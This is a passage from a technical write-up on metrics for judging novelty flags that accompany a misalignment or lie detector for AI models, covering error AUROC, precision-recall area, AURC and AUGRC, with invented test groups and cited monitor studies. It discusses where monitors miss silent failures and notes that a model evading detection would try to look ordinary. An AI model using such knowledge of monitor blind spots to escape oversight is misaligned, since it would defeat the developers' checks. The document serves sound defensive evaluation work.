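Much of the work on this measure, including *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), concerns confidence scores, which should be higher for correct verdicts, whereas a novelty flag should be higher for errors. In both cases, only the order of the scores matters. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated two classifiers that made identical predictions, one with accurate confidence scores and the other with all its scores squeezed between 0.9 and 1. Both had an error AUROC of 0.82.

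A yes/no flag has only two possible scores, so many of the pairs are ties. Let TPR now stand for the share of the detector's errors on which the flag fires, and FPR for the share of its correct verdicts on which the flag fires. An error outranks a correct verdict only if the flag fires on the error and stays silent on the correct verdict, which happens in a share $\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})$ of the pairs. The two tie if the flag fires on both or on neither. So

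$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{error}} = \mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR}) + \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\mathrm{FPR} + (1-\mathrm{TPR})(1-\mathrm{FPR})\big] = \frac{1+\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{2}.$$

A flag that always fires, never fires or fires at random scores 0.5. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, gives the same derivation and warns that software doesn't always count ties as half. Without the half points, only the first term remains, and a flag that fires at random on half of all cases scores 0.25. Two commands in the statistics package Stata returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same yes/no predictor on one small dataset.

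### The same flag, judged on novelty and on errors

Two of the four invented test groups from earlier look strange (harmless novelty and visible accuracy loss), and the flag fires on 90 of the 100 cases in each. It fires on 10 of the 100 cases in the familiar group. If the 200 strange cases are the positives and the familiar ones are the negatives, TPR is 0.9, FPR is 0.1 and the AUROC is 0.90, which would be a respectable result for a novelty detector.

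The positives are now the detector's errors, over all four groups. The detector made 100 errors, and the flag fired on 50 of them. It also fired on 150 of the 300 correct verdicts. TPR and FPR are both 0.5, so the error AUROC is 0.50.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, found a similar contrast in real models. They gave language models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. A probe on the activations separated the corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 on all five models. But among the corrupted conversations, its score was close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong final answer. The models sometimes recovered from the planted mistake, and the probe detected the mistake whether or not they did.

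Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets, including some scores with good records at detecting unfamiliar inputs. None consistently beat the simplest score, the probability that the classifier assigns to its own answer. But they tested only errors on familiar kinds of image, so a score that did badly might still be useful on unfamiliar kinds.

### How the choice of test groups changes the result

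The 0.50 over all four groups depends on which groups are in the test. Here are the results for some other choices, with the same detector and the same flag:

| Groups in the test | Errors flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Error AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0.50 |
| Visible accuracy loss only | 36 of 40 | 54 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Familiar and visible accuracy loss | 37 of 50 | 63 of 150 | 0.66 |
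| Harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss | 13 of 50 | 87 of 150 | 0.34 |
| All four | 50 of 100 | 150 of 300 | 0.50 |

The pooled error AUROC depends on which groups of cases a tester collects and how many cases come from each. The flag would appear to predict errors in a test with only familiar cases and visible accuracy loss, but would appear worse than chance in one with only harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss. With 900 familiar cases instead of 100, and the same error and flag rates, the pooled AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.60. The result therefore applies to a particular mixture of test groups, and nobody knows what mixture of new misbehaviour a deployed detector will face.

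To see where the 0.66 comes from, split the pairs by whether both cases belong to the same group. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\mathrm{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of error-correct pairs in which both cases come from the same group. The familiar and visible accuracy loss groups together give 7,500 pairs. Of these, 3,300 are within a group, so $\lambda$ is 0.44, and the AUROC on them is 0.50. On the other 4,200 it is about 0.79, because most of them compare an error from the visible accuracy loss group, where the flag nearly always fires, with a correct verdict from the familiar group, where it rarely does. The weighted average is 0.66.

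A pooled AUROC can even be higher than the AUROC in every group, as it is here. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to find breast cancer in scans from the US and the UK. Its AUROC was 0.838 on the US scans, 0.892 on the UK scans and 0.945 on both together. Cancer was present in 0.9% of the US exams and 31.4% of the UK ones, because the UK collection was enriched with cancers. The model gave UK scans higher scores whether or not they showed cancer, which raised the pooled AUROC. When Tsue and colleagues sampled cancers equally from the two countries during training, the pooled AUROC fell to 0.920 while both separate AUROCs rose.

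Bulut's own results are more extreme. Other researchers had reported that a language model's activations can predict within a few tokens whether its attempt at a maths problem will succeed. Bulut reconstructed one such probe using 128 problems, with many attempts at each. Its pooled AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, but on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its AUROC within each problem averaged 0.496. The probe had mostly learned which problems were hard. A rule that used only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem reached a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

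A developer wants a novelty flag to give a warning when a whole new kind of case defeats the detector, so differences between groups are part of what the flag should detect, whereas differences between problems were a nuisance for Bulut's question. A flag could even assess the watched model once and give every transcript from it the same score. All the within-group pairs would then be ties, so the within-group error AUROC would be exactly 0.5 however well the flag identified the model organisms on which the detector fails. A within-group AUROC of 0.5 shows that the flag can't help someone choose which verdicts to distrust inside a group. Comparing whole groups is a better way to test whether the flag fires more in the groups where accuracy falls most.

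A single within-group figure is an average over groups, so it depends on how the groups are weighted. Suppose a group with 40 errors and 60 correct verdicts has an error AUROC of 0.5, and a group with 2 errors and 98 correct verdicts has one of 0.9. With equal weights, the average is 0.70. Weighting each group by its number of error-correct pairs gives 0.53. Equal weights stop one large group from dominating, but here they give half the weight to a group with only two errors. For Bulut's probe the choice made little difference, with averages of 0.496 when problems were weighted by their number of failures and 0.515 when they were weighted by pairs. A careful study of a novelty flag would report the pooled figure, each group's figure, and the weights used for any average.

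### When error AUROC is undefined or misleading

Error AUROC compares errors with correct verdicts, so it is undefined for a test group in which the detector makes no errors. Dropping such groups from a group average makes the flag look better, because they may be the ones where it raises the most needless alarms. Suppose the detector got all 100 cases in the harmless novelty group right and the flag fired on 90 of them. A within-group average would omit these alarms, but adding the group to a pooled figure for the familiar and visible accuracy loss groups would lower the error AUROC from 0.66 to 0.56.

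With only a handful of errors, AUROC can be computed but is very imprecise. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested ways of spotting false answers from small language models. The models got only 5 to 12 questions right in each comparison, and the 95% confidence intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. Correct answers were the rare class there, but a shortage of either class has the same effect. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of confidence and deception in language models, gives an AUROC only where both classes have at least ten responses.

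Error AUROC also doesn't depend on how accurate the detector is. A detector with 1% errors and one with 40% errors can both have an error AUROC of 0.8, but a developer who followed the unflagged verdicts would be much safer with the first. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticises the metric for this and proposes AUGRC, which combines error AUROC with accuracy.

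Researchers disagree about whether to compare error AUROC across classifiers. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, used probes to catch mistakes that language models make when they call software tools. They consider AUROC reliable for comparing models with different error rates, because a change in the error rate alone doesn't affect it. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that such comparisons are invalid because each model makes different errors, so each error AUROC measures performance on a different task.

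The objection stands even though Yeats and colleagues are right about the error rate. Suppose a developer retrains the misalignment detector so that it makes 10 errors instead of 40 in the visible accuracy loss group, and the flag still fires on 90% of errors and 90% of correct verdicts there. When this group is pooled with the familiar group, the error AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The flag hasn't changed, but it now looks no better than chance because the detector improved. Comparing two novelty scores is fair if both are tested on the same verdicts of the same detector. Ashukha and colleagues also accept many comparisons of AUROC for novelty detection, because the classifier doesn't affect which cases count as novel.

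### Precision-recall area

Some studies report the area under a precision-recall curve, either instead of AUROC or alongside it. With detector errors as the positives, the curve plots precision, the share of flagged verdicts that are errors, against recall (TPR) as the flag's threshold moves. A common way to estimate the area is to go through the cases from highest to lowest novelty score, note the precision each time an error appears, and average those values.

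A perfect ranking gives an area of 1 under the precision-recall curve, while random scores give an area roughly equal to the overall error rate, not 0.5. With random scores, the cases above any threshold are a random sample of all cases, so the share of errors among them is on average the overall error rate, and the curve is roughly flat at that height. A random score would get about 0.1 in the familiar group and 0.4 in the silent accuracy loss group. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that a higher area can mean either that a score detects errors better or that the classifier makes more of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends AUROC over precision-recall area for this reason, especially when one class is much rarer than the other.

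Yeats and colleagues divide the area by the error rate, so chance level becomes 1. This helps, but the highest possible value still depends on the error rate. It is 10 if the detector is wrong 10% of the time and 2.5 if it is wrong 40% of the time.

Precision-recall area is still worth reporting when errors are rare, because it is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms near the top of the ranking. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that correcting any adjacent pair ranked in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount, whereas precision-recall area gains more from corrections at high scores. Suppose 10 of 1,000 verdicts are errors, and ten correct verdicts rank first by novelty, followed by all ten errors and then everything else. The AUROC is 0.99, but the precision-recall area is only about 0.33, and a reviewer who checked the ten most novel cases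 would find no errors.

### Early warnings for a robot

Mahato and Ren (2026) ran into several of these problems in a robotics study, *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They tested OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on five simulated tasks, with 100 episodes for each way of altering the images. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut its successes from 57 to 17. They fitted a probe to the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. The metrics work the same way as for a novelty flag, although the positives were steps before a robot's failure instead of a detector's errors, and the score came from training on failures instead of measuring novelty.

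The robot never failed in the 100 episodes with colour-shifted images, so there were no positives and AUROC was undefined. Oddly, it failed in 43 of 100 episodes with unaltered images. A monitor could have raised false alarms throughout the colour-shifted episodes without changing its AUROC for the other conditions.

On the failed episodes with the black rectangle, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.972 and a precision-recall area of 0.352. Mahato and Ren set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on unaltered images. At that threshold, it still gave an average of 3.32 warnings per episode. Some of these may have come before real failures, but an episode can fail only once, so most were probably false alarms. The warnings took up only 2.63% of the steps, but each would interrupt the robot.

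The choice of negatives also changed which monitor scored higher. When the camera image jittered, the probe had an AUROC of 0.689 on failed episodes, against 0.635 for a simpler monitor based on the average difference between failed and successful episodes. When steps from successful episodes were added as negatives, the simpler monitor scored slightly higher, at 0.731 against 0.725.

Mahato and Ren fitted and tested the probe on the same tasks, with the same starting positions and random seed. The 0.972 therefore shows that the probe could distinguish the activations before a failure in near-repeats of its training episodes, and it might do much worse on new ones. Mahato and Ren also counted the 3.32 warnings on the runs they had used to set the threshold, so the false alarm rate on new episodes could be even higher.

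## How does the error rate change as flagged cases are set aside?

A developer who sets aside every flagged case wants to know how often the detector is wrong on the rest. Error AUROC isn't enough to work this out, because the error rate also depends on how many errors the detector makes overall and how many cases are flagged. A risk-coverage curve accounts for all of these by plotting the error rate on the remaining cases against the share of cases that remain. It comes from research on selective classification, in which a classifier can decline to give a verdict. Most of that research uses the classifier's own confidence to choose which cases to decline, but a novelty score can be used instead.

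### Building the curve

Sort the test cases from least to most novel and accept the detector's verdicts in that order. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted so far, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Traub and colleagues introduced a second quantity, generalized risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all cases, accepted or not. Write $N$ for the number of cases, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th verdict in the order is wrong and 0 if it is right. After $k$ verdicts, coverage is $k/N$ and the two risks are

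$$R(k)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i,\qquad G(k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{k}e_i=\frac{k}{N}\,R(k).$$

Here are both for eight invented verdicts:

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Latest verdict | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | Right | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 37.5% | Wrong | 33% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 50% | Right | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | Right | 20% | 12.5% |
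| 6 | 75% | Wrong | 33% | 25% |
| 7 | 87.5% | Right | 29% | 25% |
| 8 | 100% | Wrong | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The developer sets aside more of the novel cases with each step up the table. In the bottom row, both risks equal the detector's overall error rate. From there, generalized risk can only fall or stay level, but selective risk can also rise, as it does when accepted verdicts drop from five to three.

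Selective risk is very noisy at low coverage, where a single error raised it from 0% to 33%. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting it when the accepted set has fewer than 50 cases.

Selective risk is the chance that an accepted verdict is wrong, which is what someone about to rely on that verdict needs to know. Generalized risk is the chance that a new case will be both accepted and wrong. If a developer accepts only the most familiar 5% of cases and the detector is wrong on a fifth of those, selective risk is 20% but generalized risk is 1%.

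### The areas under the curves

AURC is the area under the selective risk curve, which is roughly the average of $R(k)$ over all $k$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) interprets it as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random. AUGRC is the area under the generalized risk curve. Lower values are better for both.

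Two reference curves help in interpreting these areas. Write $a$ for the detector's accuracy on all the cases. A random flag leaves selective risk at $1-a$ on average whatever the coverage, so its AURC is $1-a$. Its generalized risk rises in a straight line from 0 to $1-a$, so its AUGRC is half as large. A perfect flag puts every correct verdict before every error, which keeps selective risk at zero until coverage reaches $a$. Beyond that point, every newly accepted verdict is an error, and selective risk at coverage $c$ is $1-a/c$. The areas under the perfect flag's curves are

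$$\mathrm{AURC}^{*}=(1-a)+a\ln a,\qquad \mathrm{AUGRC}^{*}=\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

Excess AURC is the difference $\mathrm{AURC}-\mathrm{AURC}^{*}$.

AUGRC also has a direct link to error AUROC. Draw two cases at random. AUGRC is the probability that the first is an error and is less novel than the second, with ties counted as half. This can happen in two ways. Both cases may be errors, with probability $(1-a)^2$, and half the time the first is the less novel of the two. Or the first may be an error and the second a correct verdict, with probability $a(1-a)$, and the error is then the less novel one with probability $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$. Adding these gives the identity that Traub and colleagues derived:

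$$\mathrm{AUGRC}=(1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

Published studies calculate the areas in slightly different ways. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) averages $R(k)$, which gives an AURC of 0.222 for the eight verdicts above. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, which gives 0.199. It also reports selective risk at 80% and 90% coverage, figures that are easier to act on than an area.

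*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that the simple average and an alternative, which gives 0.203 here, are both generally biased in small samples but approach the true value as the sample grows. The choice of method matters little except in very small tests. With 200 cases, the simple average and the straight-line method differ by at most 0.005. For AUGRC, the straight-line method, starting from zero, matches the identity exactly and gives 0.133 for the eight verdicts.

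### The four invented groups again

The familiar group and the visible accuracy loss group together have 200 cases and 50 errors, an error rate of 25%. The flag fires on 100 cases, and the detector is wrong on 37 of them. If the developer sets those cases aside, 13 errors remain among the other 100, and the error rate falls to 13%.

To draw the full curve, treat the unflagged cases as tied for least novel and the flagged ones as tied for most novel, with a random order inside each tie. Selective risk then stays at 13% on average up to 50% coverage. Beyond that, flagged cases join the accepted set, and 37% of them are errors, so selective risk at coverage $c$ is $0.37-0.12/c$. At 75% coverage, for example, it is 21%. The area is

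$$\mathrm{AURC}=0.5\times0.13+\int_{0.5}^{1}\Big(0.37-\frac{0.12}{c}\Big)\,dc\approx0.167.$$

The error AUROC for this pair of groups was 0.66, so the identity gives an AUGRC of $0.34\times0.75\times0.25+\tfrac12\times0.25^2=0.095$. Measuring the area directly gives the same number. The other combinations also have an overall error rate of 25%:

| Test | Error rate with flagged cases set aside | AURC | AUGRC |
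|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and visible accuracy loss | 13% | 0.167 | 0.095 |
| All four groups | 25% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss | 37% | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| Any of these with a random flag | 25% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Any of these with a perfect flag | 0% | 0.034 | 0.031 |

With all four groups, setting aside half the cases does not lower the error rate. In the test with harmless novelty and silent accuracy loss, it raises the error rate, because the flag removes mostly correct verdicts and leaves 37 errors among the 100 verdicts that the developer trusts.

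The improvement in the first row comes entirely from discarding most of one group. Of the 100 accepted cases, 90 are familiar and 10 come from the visible accuracy loss group, where the detector is still wrong 40% of the time. Setting aside the other 90 cases in that group removed 36 errors but also 54 correct verdicts. This may be worthwhile if someone can review the flagged cases, but the developer should not conclude that the detector is 87% accurate on unflagged cases of the new kind.

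The error rate can also fall because the proportion of misaligned cases changes. The detector in the earlier example on plain accuracy, which misses 40% of misaligned cases and falsely accuses 5% of honest ones, was wrong on 22.5% of a set with 500 of each. Suppose a flag fires on 80% of the misaligned cases and 20% of the honest ones, whether or not the verdict is right. Among the 500 unflagged cases, the detector misses 40 of 100 misaligned ones and falsely accuses 20 of 400 honest ones. The error rate drops to 12% because the flag has acted as a crude misalignment detector, although the original detector is as reliable as before on each type of case. To notice this, a study would need to report the overall error rate alongside the share of misaligned cases missed and the share of honest cases falsely accused, both among accepted verdicts.

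### Ties

A yes/no flag's AURC can depend heavily on how tied cases are ordered. Many programs sort the cases and leave ties in the order of the data file. The AURC for the familiar and visible accuracy loss groups is about 0.07 if the file lists correct verdicts before wrong ones, and about 0.34 if it lists the wrong ones first. Neither number is a meaningful measure of the flag, and a researcher could easily get the first by accident, for instance by saving errors to the end of a file.

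Ordering tied cases at random avoids this and matches a rule a developer could use. Franc and colleagues proved that the best way to reach an exact target coverage is to accept borderline cases with a fixed probability. With this flag, a developer who wanted 75% coverage would accept every unflagged case and a random half of the flagged ones.

The standard formula that Zhou and colleagues analyse accepts all tied cases at once. Each unflagged case contributes a risk of 0.13 and each flagged case a risk of 0.25, so the AURC is 0.19 instead of 0.167. If two studies treated ties differently, an AURC of 0.19 for one flag and 0.167 for another would not show which flag is better.

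A yes/no flag gives a developer one useful point on the curve, and averaging over coverages that nobody would use adds little. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models that either answer or abstain. It adjusts the threshold of a competing confidence score until its coverage matches the model's, then compares the two error rates. A researcher could compare a yes/no flag with a continuous novelty score in the same way. If the flag itself came from a continuous score, the researcher can draw the curve from that score and mark the flag's threshold on it.

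### Errors on the most familiar cases

Traub and colleagues object to AURC mainly because it puts too much weight on errors accepted early. An error at the start of the order counts towards selective risk at every coverage, and at low coverage it makes up a large share of a small accepted set. In a test of 1,000 cases, an error on the least novel case adds about 0.0075 to AURC, roughly 11 times as much as an error halfway down the order. For AUGRC, the ratio is about 2. Zhou and colleagues showed that in a large sample the AURC weight of an error is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the share of cases accepted before it. This weight grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, whereas the AUGRC weight is $1-q$.

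As a result, AURC can improve when both the detector and the ranking get worse. Traub and colleagues demonstrated this with a toy set of 20 predictions, and it is easy to build another:

| System | Positions of the errors among 20 verdicts | Accuracy | Error AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.188 | 0.054 |
| B | 8, 12, 13, 14 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.125 | 0.088 |

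System B makes more errors than system A and ranks them less well, but its AURC is a third lower, and so better, because system A's first verdict is wrong. AUGRC ranks system A higher. By the identity above, AUGRC always improves when accuracy or error AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

The same thing happened with real photographs when Traub and colleagues compared two systems on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The system with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC. The other system made 446 errors in total, but four that it accepted early accounted for much of its worse AURC. The images behind such early errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. This is a concern for tests on model organisms, where researchers still dispute whether some denials are lies. A few doubtful labels on familiar-looking cases could decide which novelty flag has the best AURC.

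Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three changed between metrics on five of the six datasets. They resampled each test set 500 times and found the rankings fairly stable under either metric, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences. The choice of metric therefore matters in practice, but the benchmark can't settle which one is right. The case for AUGRC depends on the argument about weights.

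That argument is less clear-cut for misalignment. A developer is least likely to check a verdict on a case that looks ordinary, and a model trying to avoid detection would presumably try to look ordinary. One could therefore defend AURC because it penalises the errors that developers are least likely to catch.

AURC weights errors by their position in the order of familiarity, not by their harm, so a false accusation counts as much as missed sabotage at the same position. AUGRC also gives the earliest errors the most weight, though its weights fall less steeply. A developer who thinks a missed misalignment is ten times as bad as a false accusation can build that into the loss, since generalized risk works with any loss, not just a count of errors. For a developer who plans to accept only the most familiar fifth of cases, the relevant measure is the selective risk at 20% coverage rather than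 either area.

### A better detector or a better flag?

Both areas mix the quality of the detector with the quality of the flag. This is useful for choosing a whole system but misleading for judging the flag. Take the earlier example in which retraining cuts the detector's errors in the visible accuracy loss group from 40 to 10 and the flag stays the same. Pooled with the familiar group, the results are:

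| Measure | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on all cases | 25% | 10% |
| Error rate with flagged cases set aside | 13% | 10% |
| AURC | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| AURC with a perfect flag | 0.034 | 0.005 |
| Excess AURC | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| AUGRC | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Share of the distance from random to perfect AURC | 39% | 0% |

After retraining, setting aside flagged cases no longer lowers the error rate, yet AURC and AUGRC are both much better. A reader who saw only those two scores might credit the flag for the improvement.

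Comparing the curve with the best possible one should help show how well the flag orders the cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) calls the distance between the two curves at each coverage the selective classification gap. The best curve depends only on the detector's accuracy, so a flag that ordered the cases perfectly would have no gap, however bad the detector was. The area between the curves is the excess AURC.

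But excess AURC also fell in the example, from 0.133 to 0.095, although the flag went from useful to useless. Traub and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same dependence on accuracy. The reason is that a more accurate detector leaves less room for any flag to go wrong. The distance between the AURC of a random flag and that of a perfect one is $-a\ln a$, which is 0.216 at 75% accuracy and 0.095 at 90%. Dividing by this distance removes most of the effect. The last row of the table does so, with the formula

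$$\frac{(1-a)-\mathrm{AURC}}{-a\ln a},$$

which is 0 for a random flag and 1 for a perfect one. It still overweights early errors, because it is built from AURC. The same calculation with AUGRC gives $2\,\mathrm{AUROC}-1$, or 32% before retraining and 0% after, so it adds nothing to error AUROC. Perhaps the clearest report for a novelty flag is therefore the plainest: error AUROC for the ranking, and the error rate before and after setting flagged cases aside for the practical benefit. When two flags run beside the same detector on the same cases, AUGRC and error AUROC always rank them the same way.

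The flag may cause only part of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot break the gap into five sources: cases that are ambiguous even with perfect knowledge of the inputs, a classifier too simple for the task, a score that puts cases in the wrong order, noise from a finite sample, and practical problems such as imperfect training or a shift between training and test data. They also point out that rescaling a score without changing the order of the cases cannot narrow the gap, so a developer who converts raw Mahalanobis distances into percentages this way will get exactly the same curve.

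### The gap under shift

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap as test data moved away from the training data. They sheared, rotated and shifted a two-class toy dataset, tested an image classifier on increasingly corrupted photographs, and tested a cancer classifier on data from a different hospital system. The real curve fell farther below the best possible one as the shift became more severe, which is when developers would most need selective classification to work.

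Lower accuracy alone accounts for part of this widening. When a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, the difference between random and perfect ordering grows, so even a random score's excess AURC would rise from about 0.05 to 0.31. The result therefore doesn't by itself show that the scores got worse at ordering cases, though they may well have.

The experiments also tested selective classifiers in general, not a novelty flag used beside a misalignment detector. A novelty score might do better when a test mixes familiar and shifted cases, because it should at least rank the shifted ones as more novel. Within one heavily shifted group, it may not distinguish the cases well, since nearly all of them are novel.

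### Published curves for related detectors

A short literature search turned up no risk-coverage curve for a lie detector or a scheming detector. The closest published curves are for content moderators, safety guardrails and detectors of unfaithful reasoning. In all three, the researchers sorted cases by confidence or by a trained prediction of error, so the curves show how much setting cases aside can lower the error rate, but not what effect a novelty flag would have.

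Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested language models as moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. Each model classified each item, flagging it if unsafe, and Hu sorted these decisions by the probability the model gave to its own answer. The last two columns below apply the formulas above to Hu's figures.

| Moderator | Error rate | AURC | AURC with perfect order | Share of the distance from random to perfect |
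|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 0.082 | 0.016 | 58% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 0.246 | 0.059 | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 0.300 | 0.130 | 49% |

Llama has the worst AURC of the three because it makes the most mistakes, flagging 85% of harmless content as unsafe. On these figures OLMo would be the better moderator, although Llama's confidence scores are better at separating its mistakes from its correct answers.

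Setting aside the least confident half of the decisions cut Gemma's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%. Hu found broadly similar results within individual benchmarks, so the improvement did not come from discarding the hardest benchmarks. In the invented example, the novelty flag's improvement came entirely from discarding most of one group. Repeating Hu's check with model organisms in place of benchmarks would show whether a real novelty flag lowers the error rate within each organism or only by discarding most cases from the hardest ones.

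Faulkner and colleagues come nearer to a test on held-out organisms. They tested three guardrail models, which label inputs such as harmful requests and attempted attacks, on 13 datasets. For each dataset, they trained a second model on the other 12 to predict whether the guardrail's decision was correct, then used its predictions to sort the decisions on the held-out dataset. The guardrails were wrong on 33% to 44% of the pooled cases, so a random order would give an AURC of 0.33 to 0.44. The best predictors lowered this to between 0.17 and 0.22. At an error rate of 15%, the developer could keep between 37.5% and 52% of decisions, depending on the guardrail. Faulkner and colleagues read these figures off the test data, so they are not guarantees for new data.

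The paper also shows how an improvement in AURC can hide a practical failure. To protect users' privacy, one of the predictors saw only a noisy string of bits derived from each input. It still cut AURC by 18% to 35% compared with a random order. But a developer who wanted an error rate of at most 10% could have kept only 14.4% of the decisions from one guardrail and less than 2% of those from the other two. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that AURC should not be the only metric.

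The detectors closest to misalignment detection are those in *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026), which judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it really reached its answer. *SIFT* sorts its own detector's verdicts by confidence. In the main results (the appendix gives somewhat different figures), the error rate was 32.1% on all verdicts, 20.3% on the most confident 45% and 6.3% on the most confident quarter. Removing only the least confident 15% raised the error rate slightly, to 33.5%, because the detector was right more often on those cases than on the rest.

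## How should harmless alarms and silent failures be counted?

A risk-coverage curve covers every threshold a novelty flag could have, but a developer has to pick one and deal with the alarms it raises. At that threshold, the flag can fail by firing on a correct detector verdict, which is a needless alarm, or by not firing on a wrong one, which leaves an error unflagged.

### Three shares for each group

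Suppose a test group contains $E$ detector errors and $C$ correct verdicts, and the flag fires on $E_f$ of the errors and $C_f$ of the correct verdicts. Three shares describe how well it did:

$$\text{errors flagged}=\frac{E_f}{E},\qquad \text{correct verdicts flagged}=\frac{C_f}{C},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{E_f}{E_f+C_f}.$$

The first two are the TPR and FPR that gave the error AUROC of a yes/no flag. The four invented test groups have these values:

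| Test group | Errors flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Precision | Needless alarms | Unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10% | 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 |
| Harmless novelty | 90% | 90% | 10% | 81 | 1 |
| Visible accuracy loss | 90% | 90% | 40% | 54 | 4 |
| Silent accuracy loss | 10% | 10% | 40% | 6 | 36 |
| All four | 50% | 50% | 25% | 150 | 50 |

Harmless novelty produces 81 of the 150 needless alarms, and silent accuracy loss produces 36 of the 50 unflagged errors. The bottom row shows neither problem, since a flag that fired at random on half of all cases would give the same figures.

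Reporting only one of the shares for each group isn't enough either, because each can look good where the flag is useless. In the harmless novelty group, the flag catches 90% of the errors, but only because it fires on nearly everything. In the silent accuracy loss group, its precision is 40%, as high as under visible accuracy loss, but it misses 36 of the 40 errors. Random alarms would be as precise there, because precision rises with the detector's error rate.

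With figures for each group, a reader can also work out totals for a different mix of cases. Suppose a deployed detector sees 10,000 cases, of which 9,700 are familiar and 100 come from each of the other groups. The flag then raises 1,014 needless alarms, 873 of them on familiar cases. Familiar cases produced 9 of the 150 needless alarms in the test, but in deployment they would take up most of the reviewers' time.

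Some researchers already report separate miss and false alarm rates for the detectors themselves. *AutoMonitor-Bench*, by Yang, Hu and colleagues, does this for 22 language models tested as monitors of misbehaviour.

### The same counts for a runway detector

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In the simplest case, safety gain is the share of all cases that are flagged errors, residual hazard is the share that are unflagged errors, and availability cost is the share that are needless alarms. Residual hazard is the same as generalized risk at one threshold. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate, so these measures are enough to calculate all three shares defined above.

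Dario and colleagues reported these measures for their runway detector on 2,212 ordinary images and on 15 altered versions of the same set. Their novelty flag measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and fires if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Here are four of the sets, with the percentages calculated from the published figures:

| Images | Detector's error rate | Images flagged | Errors flagged | Correct verdicts flagged | Precision |
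|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20% | 19% | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 76% | 79% | 25% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 22% | 31% |

These sets resemble the four invented groups quite closely. Medium fog was close to harmless novelty, since it raised the error rate by only 6 points but quadrupled the alarms. Frosted blur caused a silent accuracy loss. It nearly doubled the error rate, but the flag fired no more often than on unaltered images, and precision went up.

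Across all 15 altered sets, the flag caught 82% of the errors and fired on 71% of the correct verdicts. These totals don't show that the flag missed most errors on the blurred images.

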